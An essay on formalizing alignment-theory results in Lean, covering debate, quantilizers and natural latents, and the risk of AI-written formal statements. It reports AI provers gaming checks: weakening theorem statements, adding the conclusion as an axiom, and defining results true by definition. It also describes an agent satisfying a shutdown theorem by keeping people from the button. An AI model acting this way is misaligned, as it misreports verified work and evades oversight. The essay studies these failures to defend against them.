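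The most serious error was a missing assumption. The paper assumed that, among people with the same known characteristics, treatment was independent of how they would respond to it. The proof needed this to hold among people who also had the same noise. In the agent's counterexample, a coin flip decides who gets the treatment. When the noise is extreme, the treatment has a large effect on those who receive it, but would have had almost none on the others. The true average effect is 3/4, while the paper's formula gives 3/2, because it uses only the people who were treated. The authors accepted a weaker theorem with the additional assumption, and Lean then verified all seven revised results.

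This shows why a translator shouldn't repair a statement silently. Several assumptions could have made the theorem true, and only the authors could decide which one fit their purpose. But 94 readings are a lot to review, an author who approves them without much thought adds little to the model's guesses, and for older texts there may be no author left to ask.

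## What do theorems of alignment theory leave unsaid?

Alignment theory is the mathematical study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. It borrows from probability, game theory, logic and the theory of computation, and many of its results first appeared in forum posts. A reader therefore can't rely on one field's conventions to fill in what a text omits. For example, a "random variable" in probability theory may take any real value, while much of information theory is about variables with finitely many values.

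### A debate theorem in Lean

Only a few of these results have a formal version. One is about debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who couldn't answer it unaided. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, studied debates about the result of a long randomized computation, where both the debaters and the judge have limited computing power. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a Lean version of the main theorem the same day. The computation produces one bit at a time, and the protocol handles each bit as follows:

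1. Alice, one of the debaters, states the probability p that the next bit is 1.
2. Bob, the other debater, accepts or rejects p.
3. If Bob accepts, the protocol draws the bit with probability p and moves on.
4. If Bob rejects, Vera, the verifier, rules on whether p is right, and the debate ends.

If Bob never objects, the last bit is the result.

The theorem gives this protocol "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5", and Kevin Buzzard asked whether these were marks out of five. Irving explained that they are probabilities of success and only need to be above 1/2. A reader could instead take the second number as the largest probability of accepting a false claim, which some authors call "soundness". The theorem would then be worthless, because a verifier could satisfy it by ignoring the debate and accepting every claim with probability 3/5.

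The computation can consult an oracle, a source of random yes-or-no answers that stands for human judgment. The theorem assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that when the oracle's probabilities change, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times as much. The paper requires this for every pair of oracles, while the Lean version fixes one oracle and compares it with all others. Suppose a computation asks the same question ten times and outputs "yes" only if all ten replies are yes. If each reply is yes with probability p, the output is "yes" with probability p¹⁰. The paper requires K = 10, because p¹⁰ has slope 10 at p = 1. In Lean, K = 2 is enough if the fixed oracle has p = 1/2. The Lean theorem therefore assumes less, and *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's documentation, calls it slightly stronger.

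The documentation also states that the Lean version covers the protocol's correctness but not its memory use, and that it measures time only by the number of oracle queries.

Irving allowed only probability distributions with finitely many outcomes. Every expected value is then a finite sum, so nobody has to prove that it exists, and Lean's default value for an undefined integral is never used. Irving wasn't sure that this was the best design, but it suits a protocol that draws single bits.

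In later work, Irving's *Outcome indistinguishability* (2025) formalizes an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues for learning a predictor whose outputs can't be distinguished from real outcomes by a given collection of tests. Irving cautions that the original theorem also accounts for the amount of data and the number of tests. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalizes results about games between programs that can read each other's source code, with Lean proofs that use only the three standard axioms. It also mentions ModalAgents, a 2026 project on programs that decide whether to cooperate by looking for proofs about each other.

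A proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers seek funding, lists candidates for future formalization, including quantilizers, logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted) and work by John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy.

### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. A maximizer takes the action that scores best on its utility function, which can be disastrous if the function omits something people care about. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q.

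*New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the institute where Taylor worked, summarizes the main guarantee that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost at most 10 times that of drawing from the base distribution. To prove the corresponding bound for any q, let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, P(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and c(a) its cost.

1. The quantilizer keeps the base probabilities of the best actions until they add up to q, then divides them by q so that they add up to 1. An action on the boundary keeps only part of its probability. Therefore P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.
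2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) gives P(a)·c(a) ≤ γ(a)·c(a)/q.
3. Adding this up over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost.

As an example of step 1, suppose two actions have base probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the first has the higher utility, and q = 0.5. The first action keeps 0.3 and the second keeps 0.2, so the quantilizer chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

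If q = 0.1 and the base cost is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1. It is exactly 0.1 if, for example, ten actions are equally likely under the base distribution, the one with the highest utility costs 0.1, and the others cost nothing. The base cost is then 0.01, and the quantilizer always takes the costly action.

#### Costs below zero

Step 2 is valid only if c(a) is not negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Suppose two actions are equally likely and have costs 1 and −1, the agent prefers the first, and q = 1/2. The agent then always takes the first action, so its cost is 1. The base cost is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the bound would be 1 ≤ 0.

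Taylor's own formula uses a cost function with non-negative values, so the theorem already includes this condition. But MIRI's summary mentions only "cost", and a translator working only from the summary would need to add the condition. One way to satisfy it is to define an action's cost as how much worse it is than doing nothing, or 0 if it is better. The two actions then cost 1 and 0, the base cost is 1/2, and the bound is 1 ≤ 1.

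With this definition, benefits no longer cancel harms. If ordinary actions often turn out either very good or very bad, the base cost is high even when they balance out, and a bound of 1/q times that cost is a weak guarantee. MIRI lists such cases among the weaknesses of quantilizers.

#### An infinite base cost

Suppose a formalizer remembers that costs can't be negative and writes the bound with Lean's integral:

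```
theorem cost_bound {A : Type*} [MeasurableSpace A]
    (γ P : Measure A) (q : ℝ) (hq : 0 < q)
    (hP : P ≤ ENNReal.ofReal (1 / q) • γ)    -- step 1
    (c : A → ℝ) (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :        -- no negative costs
    ∫ a, c a ∂P ≤ 1 / q * ∫ a, c a ∂γ
```

This is false. Let the actions be 1, 2, 3, …, where action n has base probability 1/2ⁿ and cost 2ⁿ. Each action contributes 1/2ⁿ · 2ⁿ = 1 to the base cost, so the base cost is infinite and Lean's integral takes the default value 0. An agent with q = 1/2 that prefers action 1 always takes it, because that action alone has base probability 1/2, so its expected cost is 2. The formal bound then becomes 2 ≤ 2 · 0.

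On paper, the bound in this case is 2 ≤ ∞, which is true but useless. In Lean, it becomes a guarantee that the agent's expected cost is at most 0.

The simplest repair is a further hypothesis, `Integrable c γ`, which requires c to be measurable and to have a finite integral. Alternatively, the costs can have a type that includes infinity but no negative numbers:

```
theorem cost_bound' {A : Type*} [MeasurableSpace A]
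    (γ P : Measure A) (k : ℝ≥0∞) (hP : P ≤ k • γ)
    (c : A → ℝ≥0∞) :
    ∫⁻ a, c a ∂P ≤ k * ∫⁻ a, c a ∂γ
```

Here k stands for 1/q, and `∫⁻` is Mathlib's integral for such functions, which can be infinite. This version is true without further conditions, and the type of c already excludes negative costs.

Default values could also affect the ranking of actions. If an action's expected utility is minus infinity, Lean's integral evaluates to 0, so the action would rank above one that is certain to lose 1. If the theorem allowed q = 0, the quantilizer would become a maximizer, which is the agent Taylor wanted to avoid, and its bound would be 0 because Lean defines 1/0 as 0.

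#### What counts as one action?

A text about quantilizers can also leave open whether an "action" is a single decision or a whole plan. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, each with q = 0.1, and harm occurs only if both choices come from the top tenth. Two independent draws from the base distribution cause harm one time in 100. The agent causes it every time, or 100 times as often. The factor of 10 is correct if the agent applies q = 0.1 to whole plans, or if the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual decisions. MIRI's summary mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

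No proof assistant can make this choice or choose the cost function c. The proposal on Manifund describes theoretical AI safety as still being in a "pre-formalization stage", where the main difficulty is turning philosophical questions into mathematical ones. This seems right for quantilizers. The missing condition on the integral takes a few words to add, but the bound protects people only from harms included in c, and only if actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause them.

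### Natural latents

Two people can make the same predictions while thinking in different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts are functions of another agent's concepts. They model a concept as a latent, a variable Λ that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain the observables X₁ and X₂. Two conditions make it a natural latent:

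- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In the approximate version, the conditional entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), which measures the remaining uncertainty about Λ, is at most ε for both.

Their central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines every latent satisfying redundancy. In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias Λ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median of the results, then repeats this. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. Each batch determines the other's median to within 0.058 bits, and the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

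Wentworth and Lorell don't specify what values their variables can take. They sum probabilities of single values, such as P[X = x], as one does for discrete variables, but the bias in their example is continuous. The table shows what a translator would have to supply.

| Part of the definition | What the text states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two agents | P[X = x] is the same for every x | what this means if X is continuous |
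| Mediation | independence given Λ = λ, for every λ | what this means if Λ = λ has probability 0 |
| Approximate redundancy | H(Λ given Xᵢ) is at most ε | which entropy to use if Λ is continuous |

If X is continuous, P[X = x] is 0 for every x, so the agreement condition, read literally, holds even if Alice expects a temperature between 0 and 1 degrees and Bob expects one between 5 and 6. Readers will understand P as a probability density when X is continuous.

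#### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

A literal translation of mediation makes the central theorem false. Let X₁ and X₂ both record the same toss of a fair coin, and let Λ be a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the toss. Given Λ, the probability that both show heads is 1/2, but the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4, so Λ doesn't mediate.

The elementary formula for a conditional probability divides by P[Λ = λ], which is 0 here, and Mathlib's conditional probability is 0 in such cases. The mediation condition becomes 0 = 0 · 0, so Λ satisfies it. The result of the toss satisfies the redundancy condition because either record determines it. The theorem would then imply that Λ determines the result of the toss.

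Mathlib has a better tool for this, the Markov kernel, which assigns a probability distribution over X to each value λ. Carol's model already has this form, since it gives the distribution of the flips for every bias. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) presents the disintegration theorem, which a formalizer can use to recover a kernel when a text gives only the joint distribution of X and Λ. The theorem determines the kernel except on a set of λ with probability 0, so "for every λ" has to become "for almost every λ".

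#### Which entropy?

Wentworth and Lorell also expect the unknown bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent over many rolls. But if the bias can be any number in a range, its usual entropy is infinite. No finite number of rolls determines it exactly, so H(Λ | Xᵢ) stays infinite and no ε is large enough to bound it. The example, which appears in an explicitly informal part of the paper, works if one rounds the bias, say to one decimal place.

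Differential entropy, a version for continuous variables, wouldn't fix the definition. A number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has differential entropy 0, so it would count as determined by any observable, even an unrelated one. A Lean definition that adds up −P(y)·log P(y) over all values y has the same flaw, because every term is 0 for such a number.

The coin example still holds because its redundant variable is the median, which has few possible values, and the theorem doesn't use the entropy of the bias.

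The median also depends on a convention. If exactly 500 of the 1,000 flips are heads, the two middle results are 0 and 1. Statisticians usually average these to get 1/2, but the script that computes the 0.058 bits takes the median to be 1. This case has probability 1/1001, so the choice hardly affects the computed value.

A footnote in an earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, explains that "Y is determined by X" means the entropy of Y given X is near zero, which may or may not imply that some function of X equals Y with high probability. For discrete variables it does. If the conditional entropy is ε bits, the best guess is wrong with probability at most ε/2. The converse fails. Let Y be independent of X, equal to 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise to one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely values. Always guessing 0 is right 99% of the time, but the entropy of Y given X is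 about 10 bits.

The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that approximate natural latents containing extra random noise can be replaced by ones without it. According to a note added later, a step in that proof was invalid, and a new proof followed a year later. The new proof, from August 2026, is in Lean and covers observables with finitely many values, which avoids the difficulties with continuous observables.

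### Texts that state their conventions

Some alignment texts leave much less unsaid. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, November 2026) answers a question that Kosoy asked while looking for efficient ways to predict sequences. The paper compares two ways to describe a word of length n. A zipline program builds the word by interleaving shorter ones, so that abc, AB and 1234 become aA1bB2c. An arithmetic repetition system copies letters from equally spaced positions to later ones. Kosoy had proved that the smallest description by copying is larger than the smallest zipline program by at most a constant times n^(1/3). Mayer proved that the best possible exponent is 1/4.

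The paper states that the natural numbers include 0, that logarithms have base 2 and that positions in a word start at 0. It also defines what happens when a sequence of positions runs past the end of the word. The result about the best exponent requires an alphabet with at least two letters. With only one letter, a word such as aaaa needs at most two items, one for the first letter and one that copies each letter to the next position, so the best exponent would be 0.

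The theorem that 1/4 can't be improved applies only to words above a certain length. Its bound is

ARC(x) ≥ n^(1/4) · exp(−C·√(log n · log log n)) · ZLC(x),

where ARC and ZLC are the sizes of the smallest descriptions of the two kinds and C is a constant. At n = 1, log log n is the logarithm of 0. Lean would evaluate it as 0 and the whole factor in front of ZLC(x) as 1. A one-letter word has ARC = 1 and ZLC = 2, so the claim would be 1 ≥ 2.

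Lean has checked all the numbered statements except some comparisons that rest on cited results. A formal deduction that uses one of these unchecked comparisons takes it as a hypothesis. The project's documentation lists the differences between the formal and printed statements, such as explicit constants in place of O-notation.

*FUNDAMENTALS OF INFRA-BAYESIANISM* introduces a framework for studying learning and intelligence that also came out of Kosoy's research agenda. Infra-Bayesianism represents an agent's uncertainty as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Proofs about how such a set changes with the agent's policy specify a metric on distributions (Kantorovich–Rubinstein), the topology it induces, and the topology on sets of distributions.

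The metric in turn depends on a distance between infinite sequences of actions and observations. Mathlib gives such sequences a default topology but no default distance, so a formalizer would have to choose one, as with norms on matrices. If there are finitely many actions and observations, every distance that fits the default topology leads to the same notion of convergence. The Lipschitz constants in these proofs would still depend on the choice.

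## What does a machine-checked alignment theorem show when an AI wrote the statement?

A machine-checked proof shows that a formal statement is true, whoever wrote it. Anyone who wants to conclude something about a real AI system has two further steps to justify. For Irving's Lean version of the debate theorem, the whole chain is:

1. The proof establishes the formal statement. Lean's kernel checks this.
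2. The formal statement means what the paper's authors intended, for instance that both 3/5s are probabilities of success. Someone who understands both versions has to judge this.
3. The theorem describes actual debates. Human judges would have to behave like the theorem's oracle, which answers "yes" to each question with a fixed probability. Only evidence about people can show whether they do.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes a similar distinction for software. A proof closes the "spec-implementation gap" between what a program should do and what it does, but not the "world-spec gap", where the program meets a specification that was wrong. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes properties, specifications, implementations and reality, and considers each gap between them a substantial difficulty.

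### A translator with something to gain

A translator with no stake in the result will make some mistakes that strengthen the theorem and others that weaken it. An AI that has to deliver both a statement and a proof succeeds more often if the statement is easy to prove, so its mistakes will tend to weaken the theorem. A successful proof doesn't reveal mistakes of this kind.

An AI that translates a theorem into a formal statement has a choice wherever the text leaves a convention unstated. Suppose an alignment text includes the theorem "If the operators press the button, the agent shuts down."

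| What the sentence leaves open | Probably meant | Easier to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operators reach the button? | the agent doesn't interfere with it | no condition |
| How soon does the agent shut down? | within a minute | eventually |
| What has to shut down? | the program and any copies it made | the original program |
| How reliably? | in every run | with some probability above 0 |

Two readings in each row give 16 possible theorems, and Lean accepts a valid proof of any of them. The first row matters most. An agent that keeps everyone away from the button satisfies the easier version vacuously, because nobody ever presses it.

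If training rewards the translator whenever Lean accepts a proof, the translator may learn to prefer readings that lead to accepted proofs, even without intending to deceive. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) counts weakening a theorem's statement as reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task. In its system, a separate agent writes each statement before the prover sees it. This should help as long as training doesn't reward that agent for writing provable statements.

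### How often do AI systems take the easier reading?

The Manifund proposal reports that Claude Code has occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove, but it gives no examples or numbers.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* documents the problem in detail. It uses the term "statement drift" for changes that leave the intended claim unproved, and reports that drift occurs when a proof is difficult. AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the project's Lean library, and their early drafts included these shortcuts:

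- One lemma required a measurement of a special kind, close to a given measurement and on the same space. The draft also accepted a trivial one on an unrelated one-dimensional space.
- The paper equates a sum over the edges of a graph with a matrix expression. The draft defined the sum to be that expression, so the equation was true by definition.
- Another lemma was supposed to construct a measurement, but the draft assumed that it already existed.

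The number of gaps marked `sorry` was a misleading measure of progress. On April 29, 2026, only the main theorem still had one, but 114 of the 283 target declarations were not yet fully formalized. Restoring the intended statements raised the number of gaps to ten before the agents completed the proof on May 23. AI reviewers caught some of the drift from the intended statements, but they can share the provers' bias toward code that compiles. One of the original paper's authors audited the final theorem, and the team read its definitions down to Lean's basic notions. The audit found no drift in the finished theorem, although it is well documented in the drafts.

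Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested the incentive directly. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem had premises and a possible conclusion, and the models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and then prove or refute the conclusion. In some runs, they told the model which answer to prove, and they tried both answers for each problem. If a model proves both answers, at least one translation is wrong, unless the premises contradict each other.

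This seldom happened. On the larger set of 203 problems, at most four cases remained in any condition after the researchers excluded faulty problems. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. A hint that a literal translation might not be enough seemed to make them less careful. With the hint, 17 of 49 wrong answers rested on unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 without it.

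The researchers then separated the two tasks into stages. The model first wrote the axioms, then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added an axiom anyway in 107 of 909 runs, most often the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages reveals this immediately. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but some of its translations were already wrong in the first stage.

One problem shows both patterns. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last Summer Olympics. Readers are expected to know that these Games took place in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't derive the conclusion and added it as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula, and wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make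 the theorem trivial". The AI judge missed the change.

Models don't always exploit flaws in a formalization. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude placed assumptions about a constant in a locale before defining the constant. Those assumptions could have led to a contradiction, but Claude's proofs didn't use them to derive one. The mistake was found in review.

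This evidence suggests that AI systems sometimes make statements easier to prove, especially after a proof attempt fails. Nobody has measured how often current agents do this on long projects. Kim and colleagues tested two models, both from 2025, on short problems.

### A misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a Lean statement that resembles the conjecture but is far weaker. The statement uses the standard definitions of arithmetic and primes, and its proof needs no extra axioms and passed all six kernel checks.

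The proof uses the primes 3 and 3 for every even number from 6 upward. Their sum is 6, so the pair is wrong for every number except 6. When Karazoupis checked 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, the pair failed for 999,997 of them.

The kernels made no mistake, since the formal statement is true. The experiment isn't evidence about what AI systems do, because a person designed the statement to mislead. But running more kernels would not expose such a statement. Anyone who tests the result on the number 20 will see the problem, though few readers could test every definition in a large AI-written library this way.

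### Letting people write the statements

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the strongest case for formal proof as a way to use untrusted AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they call mathematical proof "humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGIs". However intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a falsehood, and checking its proofs takes little compute. People therefore don't need to know whether the AI is honest, as long as they know what it has proved.

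Having people write or check the statement is practical when it is much shorter than the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote the one-line statement and AI agents wrote about 13 million lines of proof. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends the same division of labor: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question."

The Manifund proposal turns this into a protocol for alignment theory. For each result:

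1. A person writes a short article in ordinary mathematical language with only the definitions and the theorem or conjecture, and notes any differences from the source.
2. The person translates the article into a Lean target file without AI assistance, leaving the nontrivial proofs blank.
3. The target file also includes sanity-check lemmas, which should be true if the definitions are right.
4. AI systems write most of the proofs, and comparator checks that they match the target file.

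For natural latents, a good sanity check would be a lemma stating that an unrelated random number between 0 and 1 does not mediate between two records of the same coin toss. This lemma is false under the literal translation of mediation, so the failed proof would expose the bad definition.

The protocol also suits results that an AI discovers by itself. The proposer suggests asking the AI to describe such a result informally, having a person formalize the description, and then asking for a proof of the formal statement.

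People make mistakes too. Browning and colleagues found that eleven of their own fifty statements were faulty. A person's mistakes at least aren't selected to make the proof easier, but a prover can still search for one that does, and a fixed target file doesn't prevent that.

The length of the statements is a more serious limit, and the proposer considers the method useful only when they are short compared with the proofs. If a theorem depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, writing them by hand could take more time than anyone is willing to spend. *Prove2Me* (2026), a platform where anyone's AI agents can contribute proofs, limits the work by having people approve only a core set of statements for each project. People must confirm each of these individually, and agents may then add any lemmas without review.

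The auditors on *Prove2Me* compare the original statement with an AI agent's translation of the Lean code back into mathematical language. Back-translations can hide errors, so it would be safer if at least one auditor also read the Lean code.

### Can a proof assistant withstand an adversary?

People developed proof assistants mainly to find their own mistakes, but an AI trained to get proofs accepted may look for weaknesses that an honest user would never encounter. Rute (2025) complained that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for adversarial situations. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will survive 48 hours of expert scrutiny within a year. They also urge people to treat new definitions with as much suspicion as new axioms.

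Supporters can reply that it is still much harder to get a flawed argument past a proof assistant than past a human reader, and that developers can repair a faulty kernel. This seems right for the first step of the chain, but it doesn't help with the second, because a correct kernel will still accept a proof of the wrong statement.

For theorems about real systems, the second and third steps also conflict. If a theorem about a reactor's control program treats the program as a simple mathematical function, the statement is easy to read but might not apply to the reactor. Including the compiler, the chip and the reactor's temperature makes the statement more realistic, but gives the auditor more definitions to check and a translator more choices to make.

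An AI can also replace a complicated program with a simpler one and verify that instead. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* avoids this by using a conventional program to translate Rust code into Lean. Separate tests then compare the behavior of the two versions.

### Definitions of safety

The Manifund proposer concedes that alignment theory needs definitions more than proofs, and the field still has no good mathematical definition of "safe". In the shutdown example, one can at least ask which reading the author meant. But if nobody has settled what "safe" means, there is no intended theorem to compare the formal one with.

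AI systems could propose definitions as well as proofs. That would speed up the work, but it would give the AI even more freedom than a translator has. A check for faithfulness compares a formal statement with its informal source, so it wouldn't find a poor definition of safety that the AI came up with itself.

The most ambitious proposals depend heavily on such definitions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. Kim and colleagues point out that people will find it hard to independently verify a specification that an AI model has translated from ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026),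 a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations are often well formed but seldom correct in meaning, and warns of "false assurance".

Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the proposal, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as everything it implies is true. For example, it could guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties.

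The disagreement partly depends on the task. In another comment, Omohundro gives the example of a machine that synthesizes DNA only if the requested sequence is on an approved list. The specification is short because a biosafety board has already decided which sequences are safe. Another commenter asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, a task for which no such list exists.

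Funding has moved toward the first kind of task. Ammann directs the Safeguarded AI program at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann announced in May 2026 that the program had moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for formal modeling and verification, and that its applications would start with cybersecurity. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and their assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so the program is also funding tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* likewise favors using proofs to secure software over trying to prove that an AI is aligned. Securing software seems the better use of formal proof for now, because people can often state what the software should do before an AI starts proving anything.
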